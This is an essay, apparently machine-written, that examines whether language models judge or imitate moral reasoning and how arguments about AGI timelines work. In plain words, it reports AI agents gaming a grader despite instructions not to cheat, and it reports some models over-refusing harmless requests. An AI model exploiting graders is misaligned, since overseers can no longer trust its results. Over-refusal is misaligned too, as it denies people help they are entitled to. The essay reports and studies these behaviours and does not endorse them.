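Chomsky and colleagues argue that true intelligence includes moral thinking. A mind can come up with almost anything, so it has to limit itself by principles about what ought and ought not to be, and be willing to criticise those principles. They think a program trained on patterns can do neither. Without restrictions, it repeats whatever people feed it, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016 after internet trolls taught it racist and misogynistic abuse. If programmers prevent this by restricting the program, it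 can't offer anything new on controversial subjects.

Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to terraform Mars, or alter it so that people could live there. ChatGPT answered that some people favour this because it would create a new habitat, that others object to changing the planet's natural state, and that the answer depends on one's perspective. When Watumull asked for its own perspective, it replied that as an AI it had none. He then asked whether its moral indifference was immoral. It answered that it couldn't make moral judgements, and that the people who design, train and use it are responsible for keeping it in line with their principles. The essay compares this to the defence of "just following orders".

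The exchange is weak evidence that ChatGPT was unable to judge, because its refusal to take sides came from OpenAI's training choices, as Aaronson said at the time. A press officer who declines to comment may still have a view. The essay's better point is that a restriction imposed from outside differs from a principle that a thinker understands and could revise.

Current models are much less evasive. *Governing AI through character* describes how Anthropic's public documents prescribe a character for Claude that leaves it some discretion to disagree with people and refuse harmful requests. The philosopher Seth Lazar writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that one of the best models will almost certainly give a more sensible answer to a moral problem than most people would. But training can produce opinions as easily as it produced evasions, so a model that takes a stand on Mars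 may still not be judging anything. To decide whether it is, we need some idea of what people do when they judge.

### The switch and the footbridge

Much of the research on people uses two stories from moral philosophy. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track. In the switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but people judge them differently. In a large online study that Marc Hauser, John Mikhail and colleagues published in 2007, about 85% of people thought it permissible to divert the trolley, and about 12% thought it permissible to push the man.

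The psychologist Jonathan Haidt would say that pushing a man to his death simply feels wrong and that people look for reasons afterwards. In 2001 he compared moral reasoning to a lawyer defending a client. His best-known evidence comes from a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and are happy about it afterwards. Most people call this wrong. They mention the risk of a deformed child or of emotional harm, and when an interviewer reminds them that the story rules out both, many keep their verdict and admit that they can't explain it. But in 2015 Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many people didn't believe the siblings would come to no harm. These people may have been judging a more plausible version of the story, in which the harms they mentioned were their real reasons for calling it wrong.

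Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, thinks that a quick emotional response against pushing the man competes with slower reasoning that counts the lives. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported that six people with damage to a part of the frontal lobes important for emotion were unusually willing to approve of harms like the one on the footbridge, as Greene's theory predicts. But counting lives doesn't always take slow reasoning. In 2019 Bence Bago and Wim De Neys made people answer such dilemmas quickly while remembering something else, then let them reconsider. Most of those who finally favoured sacrificing one person had already said so in their quick answer.

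Mikhail, a legal scholar, models his theory on Chomsky's linguistics. He proposes that people have an unconscious moral grammar that analyses an action into its goal, its means and its side effects. Diverting the trolley kills someone as a side effect, while on the footbridge the man's body is the means of stopping it. The 2007 study tested this with a side track that loops back towards the five. In one version, a heavy man on the loop would stop the trolley. In the other, a heavy object would stop it, and a man happened to be standing in front of the object. Nobody pushes anyone in either version, yet 56% approved of diverting the trolley in the first and 72% in the second. The difference supports Mikhail's theory, but since most people approved of the first version, they did not seem to be applying a strict rule against using people as means. Few people could state the distinction their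 answers followed, just as few speakers can state the rules of their grammar.

The philosopher Paul Churchland regarded moral knowledge as trained recognition. A child sees many examples of sharing, lying and bullying, and learns to recognise new ones, as a network learns to recognise faces. On this account, pushing the man resembles a typical murder, and diverting the trolley resembles steering in an emergency. The account explains why people use so many analogies when they argue about morality, but it explains the loop results less well, because the two versions look almost the same. Churchland could answer that training teaches people to give great weight to what stops the trolley, but recognition would then be close to a learned rule.

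These theories could all be partly right. Together, they suggest that the essay describes people at their best, since much everyday moral judgement is fast and hard to explain. But people do sometimes change a verdict because of an argument. Even Haidt accepts this, though he thinks it happens mostly when the argument comes from somebody else.

### Predicting a verdict and reaching one

Even if people learn to recognise wrongs by training, a model that perfectly predicts their verdicts might not be doing the same thing. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) explains why with an analogy. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematics questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. It would have learned a lot about people, possibly without learning any mathematics.

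In ethics, predicting what most people will say and judging what is right give different answers whenever most people are wrong. In 1700, someone predicting what English colonists would say about owning slaves should have said that most would accept it, but judging slavery required considering what it did to the enslaved. A few Quakers had already done so, and in 1688 a group of them in Pennsylvania signed a protest against slavery, knowing that their neighbours accepted it.

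A person can also predict a moral judgement without making it. An anthropologist may predict that a community will condemn a marriage without thinking the marriage is wrong. She is reporting the community's opinion, while a member of the community who condemns the marriage is committed to a reason, and has to explain himself if the same reason would condemn his own marriage.

Existing tests of models nevertheless focus mainly on whether a model can match human judgements, according to *Beyond Verdicts*, a review by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar. Kilov and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which a model did better than people on an ethics test, but researchers could reverse its verdicts by rewording a case without changing any morally important detail.

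### The facsimile problem

In February 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues published an article in Nature about how to test for moral competence, which means giving morally appropriate answers *because of* morally relevant considerations. They call the main obstacle the facsimile problem. A model may have learned to copy moral reasoning from the many examples in its training text, and a good copy looks the same as the original. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the article, told his university's UAB Reporter (2026) that people who talk of AI's "moral expertise" assume an ability "that we don't have tests for".

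Asking people to judge the answers doesn't solve this problem. *A moral Turing test* reports experiments in which people tried to tell whether a person or a model had written a justification for a choice. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. They showed no overall preference for the human justifications, and in especially hard cases they preferred the model's. They were also less likely to agree with a justification if they thought a machine had written it, whether or not one had.

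Haas and colleagues recommend testing systems with new cases that they are likely to get wrong if they rely on resemblance. Moore and Gottlieb give a pair of such cases in their university course notes, *Moral evaluations*. A man is infertile but doesn't know it, and he and his wife want a child. In one version, his father offers to help if the wife sleeps with him and hides it from her husband. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. In both versions, the husband would be the half-brother of the child he raises, which may remind a reader of incest. Someone who considers deception and consent will see a large difference between the versions, but a system that responds to the family relationships may condemn both.

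Testers should also change details systematically. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when planning a surprise party, and a competent judge's verdict should reflect that. The verdict shouldn't change because the lie is told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. It also shouldn't depend on the format of the question, but Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they were multiple-choice or open-ended.

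No test can settle moral disagreements between cultures. The article suggests a global effort to write tests for different cultures. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but he says future ones might.

The proposed tests would be easier to interpret if people took them too, because people don't fully meet this standard either. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order of trolley cases affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. We don't conclude from this that philosophers can't make moral judgements, so a model should fail only if irrelevant details affect it much more than they affect people, or if relevant ones affect it much less.

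### Marking models against philosophers

*MoReBench* (2025) is the most detailed attempt so far to grade models' moral reasoning rather than their verdicts. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues collected 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a model advises a person, and in others it has to act. They had 53 experts in moral philosophy list what a good analysis should include or avoid. The lists contain 23,018 points, each weighted by importance, and another model checks which points an analysis covers.

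The researchers applied these lists to the written reasoning of 14 models. The models satisfied an average of 81% of the points about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. A model's score on these lists had almost no relation to its scores in mathematics and programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is strong in both, satisfied only 27% of the points about weighing considerations. In one case it missed that students who rely on an AI chess tutor might think less for themselves and so do worse in tournaments. Claude models often wrote the kind of detached survey that annoyed Chomsky, recommending a "nuanced compromise" without saying what anyone should do.

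The low scores seem less damning for two reasons. Companies often release only a summary of a model's reasoning, which will leave points out and makes comparisons between models unreliable. Human experts didn't score high either. To check the lists, two groups of experts wrote the best 500-word analyses they could for 30 of the dilemmas, and these scored 0.53 and 0.55. The experts covered about 54% of the points by weight if the scale starts at 0, or about 77% if it starts at −1 (the formula and the text are inconsistent). Even a good expert analysis leaves out much of what another expert would list.

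In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the original comparison was unfair because the philosophers wrote lists and the models wrote essays. They gave models the philosophers' task and measured how much of each philosopher's list appeared in the model's list for the same case.

| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's list (%) | Score of the model's open answer |
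|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Points that only the models listed also outnumbered points that only the philosophers listed by more than two to one. And 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's instructions about how general each point should be. When Zhu and Lazar rewrote those lists to follow the instructions, the models' scores on their essays rose by an average of 18.4 points.

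This is good evidence that models know what kinds of thing matter in a dilemma. It is much weaker evidence of judgement, because the smallest model in the table, with only 3 billion weights, came within eight points of the best. A test that barely separates that model from Claude Opus 4.6 probably measures something easy, such as writing a long list of plausible concerns. The open answers, where a model has to choose and organise, separate the large models from the small ones much more clearly. It would also help to know how much of one philosopher's list a second philosopher would reproduce.

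### Noticing what matters

Someone who writes down a moral dilemma does part of the moral reasoning by leaving out whatever doesn't matter. Someone who comes across an injured person in the street has to pick out the injury from details such as the weather and the colour of the person's coat. Kilov and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In each, six models and a group of ordinary people analysed 12 cases, and nearly 600 other people compared pairs of the analyses without being told who had written them.

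The first experiment used tidy cases from earlier studies, and every model did at least as well as the people. For the second, the researchers wrote new cases that included irrelevant details and avoided loaded words such as "steal". Three of the six models were now worse than people at picking out what mattered. The researchers estimated a number β for each model, from which one can calculate how often a judge would prefer its analysis to a person's:

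$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

In the first experiment, GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 for this skill, which means judges would prefer its answers about 58% of the time. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a β of −0.35, or about 41%. These differences are modest, and the human answers had an advantage because the researchers had picked the best of several for each case. The second experiment also included professional philosophers, who did no better than anyone else.

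Those models were from 2024 and early 2025, and Lazar reports that newer ones largely lack the weakness. He and his colleagues generated 1,000 cases and asked newer models to list the morally relevant features of each. The researchers then added irrelevant detail, a surrounding chat or emotional distractions. The models still listed much the same features, but a very small model's answers became thoroughly confused. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy to show the remaining differences.

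The emotional distractions came from a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, which had a more worrying result. According to Zhu and Lazar, it found that irrelevant emotional context can shift models' moral verdicts by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. The two findings are compatible, since a model could list the right features while something else also affects its verdict, in which case the list would not fully explain the verdict.

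Psychologists once reported that a bad smell or a dirty desk makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly. When Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available experiments in 2015, the average effect was small, and it disappeared once they allowed for unpublished results. The study of models used different measures, so the results can't be compared directly, but people's judgements may well be steadier than models' on this point.

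### Reasons that sound mature

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral development by asking people whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug for his dying wife. The druggist is charging $2,000 for the drug, which cost him $200 to make, and Heinz can raise only half the price. Kohlberg sorted the reasons people gave into six stages. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave this and five other well-known dilemmas to 13 models and had another model assign each answer to a stage.

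| Kind of reason | Models | Typical adults |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding punishment or serving oneself (stages 1–2) | 1% | about 15% |
| Meeting expectations and keeping rules (stages 3–4) | 13% | about 65% |
| Abstract principles such as universal rights (stages 5–6) | 86% | about 20% |

Kasat and colleagues suspect that later training has taught models to sound like mature moral thinkers without making them reason that way, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They point out that models reasoned at nearly the same stage in every dilemma. They also found that some models, including Llama 4 Scout, gave high-minded reasons for choices typical of a lower stage.

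The high scores do show that sounding mature is easy for a model, since even one with 8 billion weights managed it. The rest of the argument is weaker. There is no reason to expect a model to pass through the stages of a human childhood, and a person of firm principles would also appeal to principles in all six dilemmas. The mismatch between reasons and choices would be more serious, but Kohlberg assigned stages to reasons because people at any stage may decide either way about Heinz. It is therefore doubtful that a choice can belong to a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may be circular, since developers train models to give the kind of answer that Kohlberg ranked highest. They also acknowledge that the models doing the scoring had similar training.

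Looking inside a model can show more than its choice of words. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this with 14 models, using a theory that Haidt helped to develop. It divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers averaged a model's inner activity over stories about one concern, such as cruelty, and subtracted the average for other stories. This gave a direction **v** in the activity for each concern. The directions also separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with the different concerns. The researchers then added some of a direction to the activity **h** while the model was working,

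$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much. The model's moral answers shifted in the expected way.

So these models have something like moral concepts, which they had already acquired in pretraining, and their answers depend on them. This is evidence against the idea that their moral language is only a style. But the experiment didn't test whether they weigh cruelty correctly against other things, which takes much more than having a concept of it.

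### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from practical competence, which is being disposed to act on them. People can have one without the other. A professor of ethics may know why she should keep a promise and break it anyway, while a kind person may do the right thing but explain it poorly. Nearly all the studies above test analytical competence. Lazar thinks current models have analytical competence for single cases described in text, but that much less is known about how they act.

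*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents running on its Gemini models and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to exploit the program that graded their work, and the trick spread within 27 minutes. In total, 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

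The agents that cheated had been given the instruction, and a Gemini model can explain why cheating is wrong, but that knowledge didn't reliably guide their conduct. A high score on a test of moral reasoning therefore doesn't show how an agent will behave when a shortcut to its goal appears. Plenty of people also cheat when they know better, so this isn't a difference in kind between people and models.

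Following instructions too faithfully is also a failure of judgement, and it bears on the essay's demand that a thinker should be able to criticise its principles. Lazar and two colleagues wrote requests from people who wanted help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose them, where helping would have harmed nobody. They also wrote requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions, while xAI's Grok helped with almost everything, including much that was harmful. Claude and Gemini distinguished somewhat better between the two kinds of request. Lazar blames how companies train their models rather than a lack of ability, which would fit the differences between companies. Whatever the cause, a model that defends every rule is close to what Chomsky and colleagues complained about.

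### Whether judgement needs feeling

Many people would object that a machine that feels nothing can't really think that anything is wrong. Hume held a similar view, writing that morality is "more properly felt than judged of", and philosophers who agree with him are called sentimentalists. A related view is that a judge must have something at stake. ChatGPT will never have to live on Mars, so it would lose nothing by being wrong about it.

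Studies of people with unusual emotions give this view partial support. In 2010 Maaike Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, who typically feel little guilt or sympathy, and found that their judgements were much like other people's. Later studies found some differences, but many psychopaths evidently know what is wrong and don't care. Feeling therefore seems to matter more for acting on a moral reason than for recognising one.

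Emotion may also matter for learning morality. Adults who suffer damage to the emotional parts of the frontal lobes often behave badly afterwards but can still explain how people ought to behave. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Both behaved badly and were also poor at moral reasoning, apparently because they had never learned it. Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that a child needs feelings to discover what matters to other people. A language model doesn't face that problem in the same form, because it learns from text by people who had those feelings and wrote about them.

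Having something at stake is less convincing as a requirement. Courts remove judges who stand to gain or lose from a case, because a personal interest makes their judgement worse. A good judge does care about getting the verdict right, and has a conscience and a reputation to protect. These explain why other people can rely on the judge, but they aren't part of what makes a verdict correct or a reason good.

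Lazar suggests that a competent model without feelings could be a counterexample to sentimentalism. He adds that if the model's moral judgements depended on inner activity that works like emotion, sentimentalists could claim the result as support. Either way, researchers can investigate whether a model responds to the right considerations without first establishing whether it feels anything. I think the objection that models lack feelings is strongest as a warning about conduct. Sympathy and guilt help people behave well when nobody is watching, and a model needs something that does the same job.

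### How to tell judging from imitating

If a model makes moral judgements, its stated reasons should predict its later answers. Suppose its stated reason for judging the secret conception wrong is that the wife deceives her husband. Researchers could then write new cases about wills, medical tests and football transfers, some with a deception and some without, and check whether deception changes the verdict there too. If the stated reasons predict the model's verdicts no better than the popularity of each verdict does, they don't explain those verdicts. Researchers should also give people the same test, since Haidt's theory implies that people's reasons will often fail it.

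Lazar and his colleagues have tried a simpler version. They wrote 100 sets of seven statements in which one feature that matters grows step by step. For example, a charity might save one life, then two, then five. Models chose between each statement and an unrelated alternative 20 times. A coherent judge should choose the statement more often as the number of lives rises. On a scale where 100% is perfect coherence, a base model scored 10% and the best models scored between 70% and 80%. The improvement shows that later training does more than change the tone of a model's answers. Lazar suspects that the best models still fall short because their values become less orderly on subjects their training didn't cover, but he and his colleagues haven't tested this yet.

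Interpretability could provide stronger evidence. If researchers found the activity that represents deception and suppressed it, a model that judges by reasons should stop objecting to the secret conception but keep the same opinion of the clinic. If its opinions of both changed equally, or neither changed, deception was not its reason. Researchers would also have to test how agents behave when they can gain by breaking a rule, don't know that anyone is testing them, and have good reason to follow the rule in some cases and question it in others.

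The most demanding test would be a moral version of Felin and Holweg's thought experiment about Galileo. Researchers could train a model only on text written before the Quaker protest of 1688, nearly all of which accepted slavery or ignored it, and then give it an honest description of a slave's life. If the model objected by extending to slaves a principle that its training texts applied only to other people, it would have criticised the morality it learned from, as Chomsky and colleagues said a true intelligence must. Too little text may survive from that period to train a capable model.

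## What follows for the distance to artificial general intelligence

Suppose better tests show that people weigh moral reasons and that language models only imitate people who do. That result wouldn't tell us whether AGI is two years away or fifty. Getting from "people do more than machines" to "AGI is far off" takes a longer argument, in which X is whatever people are supposed to have:

1. People have some capacity X.
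2. Present AI systems lack X.
3. A system needs X to match people across the whole range of cognitive tasks.
4. X will not come soon from extending present methods.

Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, from early 2024, is a typical case. It reports Melanie Mitchell's view that people can apply their concepts to new situations, and describes scrambled-alphabet puzzles that GPT models failed. The writer, Tom Siegfried, concludes that if machine understanding ever resembles ours, it "will probably not be based on LLMs", because babies learn concepts before words and language models start with words. The puzzles were reasonable evidence for the first two premises at the time. But the fourth premise had little support, because the order in which a system learns things doesn't settle what it can eventually learn.

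The conclusion depends on all four. If people don't have X, a machine can match them without it. If present systems already have X, its absence can't be holding them back. If a machine can do the same tasks without X, AGI can arrive without it, just as a chess program can beat every grandmaster without playing the way they do. And if more of the same training would soon supply X, the gap exists but won't last long. Something like this happened with the ARC-AGI-3 games, where the best score rose from under 1% in March 2026 to about 70% in November.

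Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give only a 41% chance (0.8<sup>4</sup>) that all four are true. Even if they are all true, they rule out only present methods, and a new method could still bring AGI soon. AGI may also be far off for some other reason if one of the premises is false.

People who reply that human thinking is pattern-matching too deny the first premise. If they are right, this argument for a long wait fails, but that doesn't show the wait will be short. GPT-2 matched patterns in 2019, and honeybees match patterns when they look for flowers, but neither has general intelligence. The Strategist's *Can artificial intelligence really think* (2025) points out that people learn to catch a ball by watching many throws, without solving Newton's equations, so a model's pattern-matching may not be so different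 from ours. It still calls current systems "not even close" to AGI, because they handle only a limited set of tasks.

The grid separates two questions that people often run together.

| | Matching people requires something more than pattern-matching | Matching people doesn't require it |
|---|---|---|
| People do more than match patterns | AGI has to wait until machines acquire the extra capacity, which could take one year or fifty. Chomsky and Larson belong here. | Machines can reach AGI by another route, without thinking as people do. |
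| People only match patterns | Impossible, since people would then fail to match themselves. It makes sense only for a standard stricter than human ability. | Nothing in principle separates machines from people, but machines may still have a great deal to learn. |

None of the boxes gives a date for artificial general intelligence. Whether people "really" reason determines which row applies, but a forecast depends at least as much on which column applies and on how fast machines are improving.

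### Three verdicts on similar systems

What AGI requires depends partly on what counts as matching people. Between 2025 and early 2026, three groups of researchers applied different definitions to the chatbots of the time, and each reached a different conclusion.

*Levels of AGI*, a framework that Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, compares a system with people who are skilled at each task. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a system that does better than half of them across a wide range of non-physical tasks is a "competent" AGI. One that beats 90% of them is an "expert", and one that beats everybody is superintelligent. The 2025 update of the framework put existing systems one level below competent, at "emerging". The competent level is a high bar, because no single person is as good as the typical professional at law, translation and chemistry.

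*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI against a single well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities, taken from a theory that psychologists built on a century of research into which test scores tend to go together. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, 4 for vision and none for storing new memories.

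A forecast based on these totals can hide a lack of progress in individual abilities. GPT-5 came out about 2.4 years after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher, so a straight line through their totals reaches 100% around the beginning of 2029. But both models scored 0 for storing memories, and a straight line through those scores stays at 0. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about their total for this reason, since a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia that made it useless for many jobs.

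Their test has a clear advantage, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out in comparing rival definitions. The ten abilities come from an existing theory about people, so nobody can quietly drop the ones that a system fails. The paper also finds that the definition leaves open whether doing well when prompted is enough.

The third verdict is that AGI has arrived. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made this claim about much weaker models, comparing them to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist (Chen, Belkin and colleagues) made it again in Nature, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Their starting definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is a system that can do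 almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They say that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, and that we should judge machines' intelligence as we judge other people's, by what they say and do.

| | *Levels of AGI* | Hendrycks and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Skilled adults, task by task | One well-educated adult | People in general |
| What a system must do | Beat at least half of them on a wide range of tasks | Score 100% on ten abilities | Almost all cognitive tasks, with no exact threshold |
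| Physical skill | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Verdict | "Emerging" AGI | GPT-5 is at 57% | AGI is here |

Chen and colleagues' answers to objections depend heavily on their definition of AGI. They answer the complaint that models need far more data than children by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess skill, but learning an unfamiliar job in a week is also a cognitive task, and for that task the speed of learning is the skill. They answer the claim that intelligence needs a body by saying that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story objected that they define AGI by what humans can do, yet call it biased to demand human motor skills. Another commenter, Will Conner, thought they were too quick to dismiss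 the idea that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations.

*Turing cycles* (2026), another reply, objects more to the question than to the answer, and notes that the essay switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same thing.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI by whether a system has to *do* tasks immediately or be able to *learn* them. They also sort them by which tasks count: any task, any important task, any task humans can do, or any important task humans can do. Together these distinctions give eight kinds of AGI, and a system could reach some of them years before others.

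### Performance and process

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, rejects any definition of intelligence based on what a system does. He says a large enough look-up table could in principle hold a typed conversation on any subject, and nobody would call the table intelligent. For messages of just 100 tokens, with the K2-Horizon vocabulary, such a table would need about 10<sup>540</sup> entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the example is about what "intelligence" means.

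He is right that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. But he also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, which assumes that language models are unintelligent. The experiments on addition and planning described earlier found that models do more than look things up. And for many purposes, such as replacing a company's lawyers, the look-up table would count as AGI if anyone could build it, because how it worked wouldn't matter.

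In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known way a model generates text is enough to explain its behaviour. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only given evidence that the way it generates its output could not fully explain its behaviour. No machine could meet that standard, and people might not meet it either, since a complete account of someone's neurons would presumably explain what that person says. Researchers also understand how a model is trained in far more detail than they understand the procedures it learned.

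Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus offer better evidence that process matters in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they understood what a person is. In a more recent comparison, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed in their final ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models confidently gave a rating.

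That is a difference in performance as well as process, and a test that gave credit for saying "I don't know" would detect it. Knowing about the process is most useful for predicting what a system will do in cases nobody has tested. Quanta Magazine similarly says that whether models reason as people do determines how closely we need to supervise them.

A *human-like* system thinks in roughly the way people do, while a *human-level* one gets results as good as people's in any way it can. Siegfried's conclusion was about human-like understanding, so it could be correct even if a language model reached human level next year. The test by Hendrycks and colleagues falls somewhere in between. They test whether a system has each ability people have, and they discourage using strength in one to make up for weakness in another. But a deaf and blind person would lose most of the 20 points for vision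 and hearing, and no one would say she lacked general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that there is a single scale from simple machines to people on which to measure the distance to AGI. They expect AI to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, in combinations that no person has. On that view, a machine could be far ahead of people at mathematics and behind them at remembering yesterday's meeting, so there would be no single distance between it and AGI.

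### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024) that no amount of progress with present methods will be enough. They say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, so that any AI built in the near future is at best a "decoy". If they are right, the fourth premise holds for machine learning in general, whatever X is.

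They begin by stating the engineer's task as a mathematical problem. An engineer can collect examples of situations, each paired with what a person did in it. From these the engineer's learning method has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, that meets the condition

$$p_A - \frac{h}{b} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

Here $p_A$ is the chance that *A* does something human-like in a situation of size *n* drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and *h* of the *b* possible behaviours are human-like. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 5% of the time, and *A* only has to do slightly better. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations get larger, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. An engineer who can't meet this low standard can't build AGI this way either.

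The proof then proceeds in three steps:

1. It takes a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies questions with yes-or-no answers and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that learning problems of this kind are NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for them would also solve 3-SAT efficiently. Most computer scientists think that is impossible. (The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 are faster than anyone expected but not efficient in this sense, so this step is still plausible.)
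3. Now suppose that the engineer has an efficient learning method. Give it the questions and answers as if they were situations and behaviours, then try the resulting program on new questions. If it beats chance, a short program exists. If repeated attempts never produce one that does, none exists. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so it can't exist.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof's last step. $\mathcal{D}$ starts as the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but by the end it can be any distribution, including one designed to be unlearnable. Human behaviour has a lot of structure; for instance, people who play chess nearly always make legal moves. A method could learn from data like that and still fail on arbitrary questions and answers, in which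 case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof does establish that no efficient method learns everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy adds that someone could replace "human cognition" with "recognising objects in photographs" throughout the proof without changing its mathematics. The proof would then show that no network can learn to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but a network did so in 2012. A defender could fairly answer that intractability concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so success at one size doesn't contradict it. Even so, the proof still substitutes arbitrary data for human behaviour.

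Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair their proof by showing that some part of human behaviour is as hard to learn as arbitrary data. For example, people can encrypt a message by following a recipe, and nobody can learn to predict the result without the key. But AGI wouldn't need to predict it, since people can't either. Someone would also have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that no inductive bias makes it learnable. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that the proof is impossible to repair, and he also says that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

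### What experts expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question was about one route to AGI, not about when it will arrive, though people often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far away. It is also hard to say whether the majority was right, because the systems of late 2026 use far more reinforcement learning and more tools than those the respondents knew, and it is a matter of taste whether that counts as scaling up or as a new approach.

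The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The researchers did not give even odds that machines could fully automate every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks.

Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues argue that AGI is the wrong goal. They say people are specialised and seem general only because we can't see our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever but plays far worse than an ordinary chess program. They would rather measure how fast a system learns useful new tasks, and they expect progress to come from systems with world models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected to this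 argument, saying that brains are general because they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no one has unlimited time or memory.

Carlsen shows that people aren't the best at everything, but "general" doesn't have to mean "best". Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to a theorem that no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem counts against a machine that excels at everything computable, but it has little bearing on a machine that matches people, because the problems people face are a small and highly structured selection. Guerzhoy gives much the same reason.

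Marcus denies that AGI has arrived. In the February reply, he and his co-authors say that current systems lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and rely on people to set up and check their work. They also say that proofs of open problems showed only rapid recombination of known techniques, a claim that was easier to defend before the mathematical results of May to November. He praised GPT-6 Astra in September but didn't change his verdict on AGI. Neither he nor LeCun argues that AGI is impossible, and their objections are compatible with AGI arriving soon through systems that contain world models.

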